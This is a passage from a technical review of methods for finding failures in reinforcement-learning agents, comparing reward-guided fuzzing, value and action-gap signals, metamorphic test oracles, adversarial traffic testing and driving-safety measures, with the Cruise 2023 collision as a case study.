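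| Method | Uses reward | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | No | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | Yes | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | Yes | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QDFuzz | Yes | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | No | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Prior Random Testing | No | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

Reward guidance was much worse than random testing in Cart Pole, no better in Lunar Lander and much better in Mountain Car. Lin and colleagues explain this by mapping the total reward for thousands of starts:

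- In Cart Pole, the agent earns one point for each step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 500. Every successful run therefore earns exactly 500, whether it was easy or nearly failed, so the reward gives the search no direction.
- In Lunar Lander, some safe starts earn little reward, and these can draw the search away from the failures.
- In Mountain Car, the agent loses one point per step and fails if it takes too long. Starts close to the failures are slow but successful, so the reward falls as the search approaches them.
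- In Humanoid, some failures lie near starts with medium reward, but starts with high reward surround them. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz found a failure quickly in some repeats and very slowly in others.

Searching for low total reward therefore helps find failures when near misses also earn less than comfortable successes. Mountain Car meets this condition almost by definition, because its reward and its failure rule are both based on time.

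Even the Mountain Car result depends on whether one counts the preparation. MDPFuzz's 96 tests don't include the 2,000 earlier runs that supplied its stored starts. At this agent's failure rate, 2,000 random starts would contain about one failure on average, so someone who wanted a single failure would have gained little from the search. It could still help someone who wanted many, because the preparation happens only once.

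Prior Random Testing, Lin and colleagues' own method, does not use reward. People first specify which starting conditions look hardest, such as a high initial speed in Cart Pole. The method then places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones, beginning with the hard regions. "Failure-based" in the study's title refers to this prior knowledge of where failures are likely, not to a record of past failures.

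The method needed fewer than half as many tests as random testing on every task. Its lead over CureFuzz and QDFuzz in Humanoid could be due to chance. Its tests were also the most evenly spread, followed by those of random testing. QDFuzz concentrated its tests on a few regions and missed one group of Cart Pole failures.

The human guesses were sometimes wrong. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected the bottom of the valley to be hardest, but the failures were further up the slope, and MDPFuzz needed fewer tests on this task. The researchers also changed the range of possible starts in three tasks. In two of those, their method tests the edges of the range first, so it benefits if the range extends to very difficult starts.

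Neither 2026 study tested a predictor trained on past failures, like the one Uesato and colleagues used. Such a predictor learns from failures directly, so it can work even when near misses don't earn less reward. Comparing it with MDPFuzz on the same agents would show how many failures MDPFuzz misses by relying on reward instead.

### When cooperating agents predict different returns

Value estimates can also guide a search before the agent takes a single step. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams whose members learn from a shared reward. Team members should therefore predict similar returns from the same situation. The researchers' method, DisQ, adds up the differences between every pair of agents:

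$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_a Q_i(s,a)-\max_a Q_j(s,a)\Big|$$

Each agent calculates its values from its own view of the state. $D$ compares the agents' highest estimates, whereas the action gap compares actions. $D$ is zero if all agents expect the same return, even if that return is very low. DisQ runs a test only if $D$ is above a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set so that about one start in ten would qualify.

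In one example, two agents had to cover two landmarks without colliding. Both predicted a return of about −40, but their best estimates differed by 4.5, above the threshold of 3.79. The actual return was −83.07. Part of the gap may come from discounting, which shrinks predictions toward zero but doesn't affect a plain sum of rewards. Still, the small disagreement flagged a starting state where both agents predicted far too high a return.

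The researchers counted a run as a failure if its return was as low as the lowest 5% under random testing. They tried 16 combinations of task, team size and training method. When DisQ filtered random starts, the failure rate rose significantly in ten combinations, fell in one and showed no clear change in five. The highest failure rate was in a game where one agent tells another where to go: 11.4% of the selected runs failed, compared with 5% of random ones.

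DisQ still misses most failures. In the landmark task with two agents, it flagged about 10% of starts and caught 16% of failures when the agents shared a network, or 22% when each had its own. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, 63% to 85% of failures showed no large disagreement at any point. Agreement isn't a sign of safety, because agents with the same blind spot can make the same wrong estimate.

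Because Gross and colleagues define failure by low reward, their main results can't show whether low reward means harm. But they also counted collisions in the landmark task, and low reward was a real but weak sign of them. Among agents that shared a network, a collision occurred in 22.1% of the runs with the lowest 5% of returns and 15.9% of the others. For agents with separate networks, the figures were 47.6% and 21.7%. An alarm that flagged the lowest 5% of returns would therefore have caught only about 7% of the runs with a collision in the first case and 10% in the second.

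### What counts as a fault

A search for low reward may also find situations that no agent could have survived, like the unavoidable skid. Such a run tells developers nothing about what the agent has learned. What they want to know is how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy:

$$V^*(s)-V_\pi(s)$$

In the earlier driving example, this difference is zero for both the skid and the traffic jam, despite their low values. For the pedestrian, when the car fails to brake one time in ten, the difference is 8 − (−2.8) = 10.8.

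However, $V^*$ is unknown for most tasks. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) points out that deciding whether the agent is at fault in a given state is as hard as finding the best plan from that state. Software testers call a rule that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and they have developed several ways to test without a perfect one.

The simplest way to exclude hopeless cases is to allow only starts that someone could survive. Pang and colleagues began each CARLA run with the agent's car stationary and relied on the simulator to keep other vehicles from causing a crash, so that stopping would always be safe. However, starting from a standstill also excludes any danger that begins with the car already moving.

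Another option is to count a failure only if a more reliable agent succeeds from the same start, as Kang and colleagues did. In CARLA they used the agent from *CaRL*, which failed from 2.5% of random starts. This makes it likely that every counted failure was avoidable, but it misses weaknesses the two agents share, because it discards any start where both fail, even if a competent human driver would have coped.

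Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, found a way to prove some faults without a second agent. They compare a situation $s$ with an easier version $t$, for example one in which an obstacle is easier to avoid. If the agent does worse in the easier version, it must be at fault there:

$$V^*(t)\;\ge\;V^*(s)\;\ge\;V_\pi(s)\;>\;V_\pi(t)$$

If an agent scores lower in an easier situation than in a harder one, a better policy must exist for the easier one, because the best policy would score at least as high there as the agent did in the harder one. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead but hits one 40 metres ahead, at the same speed, has a fault in the second case. Eniser and colleagues tested this method on three Atari-like games, using easier versions that they designed by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy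 Testing* shows how to generate such comparisons automatically for planning problems with known rules.

*Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing agents, notes that passing such comparisons is necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient. For example, a car that hits pedestrians at both 20 and 40 metres does equally badly in both situations, so the comparison doesn't reveal the fault. The agent that Rupprecht and colleagues trained among careful pedestrians might pass for this reason.

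Comparisons can also reveal problems in runs that succeed. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) used them in more than 11,000 simulated runs of robots that follow spoken or written instructions. They exposed flaws in how a robot carried out its task, which a check of the final result alone can miss. But an inconsistent action isn't always dangerous. When Pang and colleagues forced a driving agent to steer hard left or right in 1% of frames, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Even when they did this in half of all frames, only 11.5% of runs ended in a collision.

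### Testing at the last point of escape

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) look for the moments just before an accident becomes unavoidable. They call a state bad if every policy that starts there is certain to end in a safety violation, as in the skid. A boundary state is not itself bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. The pedestrian stepping out is a boundary state if continuing makes a collision certain and braking prevents it.

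A program finds boundary states by exploring the game one action at a time. When it reaches a violation, it goes back a step and tries something else. If every action from a state fails, it goes back further. The boundary states are the states on its completed route to the goal where it had to abandon a branch. If the game is partly random, the program repeats each action to see its different outcomes. It needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten.

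Tappler and colleagues then place the agent in each boundary state, and a few steps before and after it on the successful route, and count how often the agent violates safety. They avoid starting it in bad states, because it could not escape from them. A search for the lowest possible value would tend to find those states. Boundary states need not have low values, because a good policy may still do well from them, but the probability of failure there often differs greatly between actions.

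This method needs a simulator and a definition of a safety violation, but no value estimates. It tests the agent only near the route that the program happened to find, so it would miss a boundary state on a different route that the agent might prefer.

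## What the evidence from driving shows

On a real road, researchers cannot return a car to the last point where it could have escaped danger and let it try again, so they have to look for danger in recordings, in simulations or on test tracks. A more basic difficulty is that the 2019 proposal assumes the agent estimates how much reward it can still earn, but the software in a driverless car may not produce such an estimate.

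### What driverless cars compute

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system behind the company's driverless cars. One model proposes a trajectory (a path and the speeds along it), and a separate onboard layer verifies it. Waymo trains the driving model partly on recorded driving and partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties. Waymo does not say in this document whether a car on the road estimates its expected return.

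Waymo calls another part of its system the Critic, but this may not be a critic in the sense used so far. After a drive, it goes through the logs, flags poor driving and rates its quality. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. Waymo has not published how many incidents the Critic misses or how many of its flags are false alarms. In a later post, Waymo (2026) argues that driving, simulation and evaluation must be built together with safety governance, and again does not mention expected reward as a sign of danger.

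PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in self-driving trucks. The company trains simulated drivers by having them interact, and sometimes makes the traffic harder, for example by telling 60% of the drivers to change lanes at once. On the road, the truck's planner generates several trajectories. A safety layer called Guardrails removes those that fail a collision check or break other basic constraints, and the truck follows the best remaining one.

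In a planner like this, the score of the best candidate roughly resembles a state value, and the difference between the best and worst candidates' scores roughly resembles an action gap. The share of candidates that fail the collision check is a third possible sign of risk, and it does not depend on comfort or progress. If every candidate fails, the truck is in a situation like the unavoidable skid. PlusAI does not report using any of these measures as an alarm.

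*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) had already proposed keeping safety out of the learned part. In its design, a learned policy makes strategic choices, such as which cars to overtake, and these determine a score for each possible trajectory. A second, non-learned part then picks the best-scoring trajectory that satisfies hard safety constraints. The paper keeps safety separate because accidents are rare. If one trip in a million ends in an accident and the other rewards on a trip add up to about 1, the penalty has to be around a million to affect the expected return much. The learner also needs about a million trips to see a single accident.

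When constraints handle safety, the cost mainly measures comfort and progress. A high cost could still indicate risk if the constraints have ruled out every comfortable option, but it could also mean that the car is stuck behind a lorry.

*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) instead uses a failure critic with a time limit, like the one described earlier. The critic is a classifier, trained on simulated runs, that predicts whether a collision will occur within a set number of planning steps. The planner uses these predictions to revise unsafe motions, taking earlier attempts into account. Developers have evidently found it useful to check for collisions separately from reward, but this does not prove that a value estimate would have been a worse warning.

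### A critic that recognizes danger in simulation

The best evidence for low values as a sign of risk in driving comes from Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, in which the same network controlled every road user. The policy was rewarded for reaching goals and penalized for collisions, leaving the road, discomfort and other faults, with larger penalties for collisions at high speed.

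To test whether the critic's estimates reflected danger, the researchers placed a car at every position on a stretch of road, at several speeds, and recorded the estimates. The critic gave low values to a car taking a sharp corner too fast and to a car about to hit another. In one test, another vehicle was moving at 36 km/h. A stationary car received low values in front of that vehicle, where it was likely to be hit, while a faster car received them behind the vehicle, where it would run into it. The estimates therefore depended on the car's speed as well as its closeness to other vehicles.

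The critic also responded to danger the car could do nothing about. When a speeding car approached a queue at a red light, the value estimate could fall even though the policy's action did not change. An action gap would tend to miss this danger, as it misses the unavoidable skid.

These results show that a critic trained on enough experience can locate danger quite precisely. They don't measure how well it would work as an alarm, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present maps of selected scenes and do not count hits and false alarms. Another of their maps illustrates the familiar problem with delays. An obstruction 156 metres ahead lowered the value estimate by up to 0.6, about a fifth of the range in the maps of dangerous positions, even though the car just took another route.

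The alarm threshold would also depend on the driver. During training, each simulated driver had its own random reward weights for collisions, comfort and other terms, and the critic received them as input. The critic could therefore give the same scene a very low value for a cautious driver and an ordinary value for a reckless one, even if both were equally likely to crash.

Few of the agent's own failures were useful for testing the critic. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault, which is far too few to estimate the critic's recall. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car, or the scenario began with the car already touching someone.

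Which risks lower a critic's estimate depends on the reward. Sisask and colleagues followed the same approach for a real city, where they eventually want to deploy their policies, but found that the agents had no incentive to stop at stop signs. A critic trained on such a reward is unlikely to lower its estimate when the car drives past a stop sign without stopping, unless it also predicts a collision.

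Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used the advantage, rather than low values, to decide which experience to learn from. The advantage estimates how much better or worse an action was than the critic expected. If the critic predicted a return of 5 and the action led to an estimated return of 2, the advantage is −3. They discarded every step whose advantage, ignoring its sign, was below 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removed about 80% of the data, more than doubled the speed of training and seemed to produce more robust policies.

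A trained agent therefore has little left to learn from most driving. But a large advantage indicates that an outcome was unexpected, which doesn't necessarily mean it was dangerous. If the critic fully predicts an unavoidable crash, its value estimate is already very low and the advantage is close to zero. A search for large advantages would miss these states, which a low-value alarm handles best.

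### Testing a car with dangerous traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the traffic instead of the car. In their simplest experiment, an agent controlled the eight vehicles closest to the car being tested. It received a reward of 20 if the car crashed and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. The value of a state for this agent is therefore 20 times the probability that the car will crash, so a high value means danger.

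The difficulty was learning those values. Most moments in traffic have nothing to do with a crash, and the few that do can get lost among them. Feng and colleagues' solution was to discard the uncritical states, which they define as those where every action has the same value:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

In such a state the action gap is zero. This gap is between the actions of the surrounding vehicles, not those of the car being tested.

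Leaving these states out does not distort what the agent learns. The training method adjusts the policy by a sum over actions, in which each action's value is multiplied by a term that describes how to make that action more likely. If every action has the same value, the sum vanishes:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\, v_\pi(s) \;=\; v_\pi(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a|s) \;=\; v_\pi(s)\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

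The probabilities add up to 1, so no adjustment can change their sum. Samples from such states contribute only noise. Under an assumption that Feng and colleagues consider reasonable early in training, keeping 1% of the states cuts the variance of the adjustments to about 1% of its original value.

The theory identifies critical states by their action gaps, but the experiment could not, because the agent had not yet learned the action values. The experiment instead used a direct measure of danger, a deliberately generous estimate of the probability that the car would crash within about a second. This measure had to include every critical state, even if it also included harmless ones, so it needed high recall but could have low precision.

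The filter removed 99.3% of the steps in the simple experiment. The agent trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical agent trained on all the steps made no progress.

### How the crash rates were checked

Feng and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate how often the car would crash in normal traffic. They built simulated drivers from recordings of real ones, then trained an agent to decide when the most threatening vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre. They weighted the crashes to correct for the extra danger, as Uesato and colleagues did with hard starting conditions. The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

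| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

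On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The speed-ups there were larger, but they are not directly comparable with the others because the researchers simplified the traffic to keep the number of tests manageable.

The estimates for the two-lane highway were checked against about 234 million simulated runs in normal traffic. The car crashed in 0.000016% of these, compared with 0.32% of 3.15 million runs in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, overall and for each type of crash. The speeds at impact and the distances in near misses matched too.

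This is a serious check, but the benchmark contains few crashes. A rate of 0.000016% in 234 million runs amounts to about 37 crashes, whereas the trained traffic produced about 10,000. Thirty-seven crashes are enough to roughly confirm the overall rate, but they provide little evidence about any one type of crash. The benchmark was also a simulation of normal traffic, not a record of real crashes.

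The track tests also left out the danger of failing to notice another road user, because the car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio. A car that drives well when it knows where everyone is may still hit a pedestrian it has not recognized.

### Predicting which scenes a planner will fail

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, looked for dangerous scenes in Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Waymo developers routinely test new planning software by letting it drive through recorded scenes in simulation. The researchers collected simulated runs in which the planner caused a collision or near miss, then trained a network to predict these outcomes from the recording alone. The training data included 5,600 scenes with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without one.

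Bad outcomes are so rare that the researchers left the vast majority of the good ones out of the training data. The network's scores therefore rank scenes by difficulty but are not probabilities, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such scenes end badly.

The researchers then used the scores to choose training data for a new agent. This agent learned to imitate recorded driving, so it didn't need a hand-written reward function. The recordings totaled more than 14,000 hours and were divided into over five million ten-second scenes. The table shows the results on 20,000 randomly chosen test scenes. Failures include collisions, leaving the road and leaving the planned route.

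| Training scenes | Collisions | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| A tenth of the data, with more and more hard scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Training on ten times as much ordinary data made no clear difference, but choosing harder scenes reduced collisions by about 15%. An agent trained only on the hardest scenes did no better than the ordinary one in easy scenes, and in some respects did worse. Starting with a balanced mixture and gradually shifting towards the hard scenes gave the best overall result.

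The new agent's collision rate also rose with the difficulty score, and this result matters more for warning signs. The network had learned from other planners and from recordings made more than six months earlier, so the score predicted failures of an agent absent from the network's training data. The evidence on value estimates in driving includes no comparable test.

Part of this success may come from simply separating empty roads from busy ones. The researchers roughly estimate that Waymo's own car was the only thing moving in half of the scenes, so a score that did nothing more than this would predict collisions to some extent. They acknowledge that a simple rule for removing quiet scenes might replace their network, but they did not compare the score with such a rule or with a value estimate.

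The score could not serve as a live alarm in this form because it rates a whole ten-second recording, including what other road users did later in the scene. It also treats a near miss like a serious crash. The agent tested was also far from ready for the road, since it collided in 1.46% of ten-second scenes, or about once every eleven minutes.

### Traffic measures and their blind spots

Road engineers have long had to judge danger without waiting for crashes, so they count more common events that resemble crashes, such as near misses. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines two standard measures. Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed its movement. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving an area where paths cross and another arriving there.

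For a car following another, time to collision is the distance between them divided by the difference in speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{behind}} - v_{\text{ahead}}}$$

A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind one travelling at 12, has a time to collision of 3.3 seconds. If both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite because they will never collide.

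Time to collision can be calculated without training data and has an obvious physical meaning. But according to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026), such measures rest mainly on assumptions about motion and are not calibrated directly against real collisions. For example, the time to collision is infinite for a pedestrian standing at the kerb until they step out, and short for a driver approaching a queue at a red light, although almost every driver will brake in time.

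A measure can also indicate safety just before a crash. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) tested two networks, each designed to control a car's speed so that it stayed two seconds behind the car in front. They trained an agent driving the front car to cause a collision, with a reward that increased as the time gap shrank.

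One network learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated tests, where the imitation network even appeared safer. Against the trained driver, the imitation network crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 runs, while the reinforcement learning network crashed 16 times.

The imitation network kept accelerating whenever it was more than two seconds behind, even if the car ahead was braking hard. The car in the example above will hit the car ahead in 3.3 seconds unless one of them changes speed, even though its time gap is exactly two seconds, which is perfect by that measure alone. A measure that ignores the difference in speed can't detect this fault, just as a critic can miss a danger that its reward or training left out.

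More elaborate measures avoid fixed assumptions about motion. *PRISMA* (2023) presents a method that simulates many ways a situation could continue to estimate the risk. The simulation can include a model of a particular automated driving system, so the estimate reflects how that system would respond. This estimate is similar to the failure probability discussed earlier, but it comes from simulated outcomes rather than from a critic trained alongside the driver.

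Driving rewards can also include traffic measures. Abouelazm and colleagues describe rewards with a penalty that grows as the time to collision falls below a threshold. A critic trained on such a reward will give low values to many states with a short time to collision, so its warnings would be useful only if they caught dangers that calculating the time to collision directly would miss, or raised fewer false alarms.

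### Checking a measure against real crashes

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. The dataset is unusually large for such a comparison, covering about 166,000 stretches of road and 1.7 million crashes. Stretches with hard braking were 18 times as common as stretches with a reported crash, which makes hard braking an attractive measure.

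After accounting for traffic volume, road type, the number of lanes and the presence of ramps, the researchers found that roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient for the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, ten times as much hard braking is associated with about 70% more crashes in Virginia but only 5% more in California.

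Hard braking can still identify extreme places. At one motorway junction in California, with more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on an average freeway in the state. Even there, a crash happened only about once every six or seven weeks. Engineers can use hard braking to decide which junction to redesign. The study does not show whether a driver could use it to recognize that the next few seconds are dangerous, because it compared places rather than moments. The braking data also came from recent months, while the crashes were from earlier years.

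No published study appears to have tested whether extreme value estimates precede incidents on real roads. The closest work is the maps by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, which come entirely from simulation.

In traffic research, Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes: the two should have similar causes, and places or drivers with more of one should have more of the other. Such a study would probably have to show that low values meet the same conditions. Low values caused by traffic jams would fail the first. A value-based alarm would also need to outperform time to collision on the same recordings, at the same rate of false alarms.

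Crashes are so rare that this test would require a lot of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. At 50 km/h, that is about 16,600 hours of driving, so an alarm that went off once an hour would go off about 16,600 times per crash, even if it caught every crash. Measuring recall to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 crashes, or 83 million km at the human crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had driven well over 100 million miles (160 million km) without a human driver. A company with such a fleet could probably run the test, especially if it included less serious collisions, but outside researchers would need its data.

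### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

A collision in October 2023 shows a danger that any measure based on a car's own view of the situation could miss. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

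The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent investigated the incident for Cruise, which published their findings in January 2024. The taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact is often sensible because it clears the lane, but it was dangerous with a person under the car.

The published findings do not indicate that the taxi computed an expected reward. Suppose a similar car did, and rated pulling over at −1 and staying in the lane at −5 because a stationary car blocks traffic. These numbers are invented, but they would be reasonable after a minor side impact. The best value, −1, is not unusual, and the gap is only 4. If the car had known about the person underneath, it might have rated pulling over at −1,000. Staying in the lane would then have been the better choice, and the gap would have been 995.

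A failure critic that relied on the same mistaken classification would have had the same problem. Even a perfectly trained critic, which had learned from thousands of crashes that driving over a person is catastrophic, could have predicted almost no risk because it would have been judging the wrong situation. This differs from the pedestrian simulator, where the agent had never learned that people might step in front of it.

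A second layer of checks helps only if it has information the first layer lacks. Waymo's validation layer and PlusAI's Guardrails can reject a trajectory that would hit a known obstacle, but a collision check cannot protect someone the car is no longer tracking. A sensor that detects something under the car might have prevented the second movement. A rule that the car must stay stopped after hitting a person until someone has looked underneath might also have prevented it, but that rule would need a reliable way to recognize that the car had hit a person.
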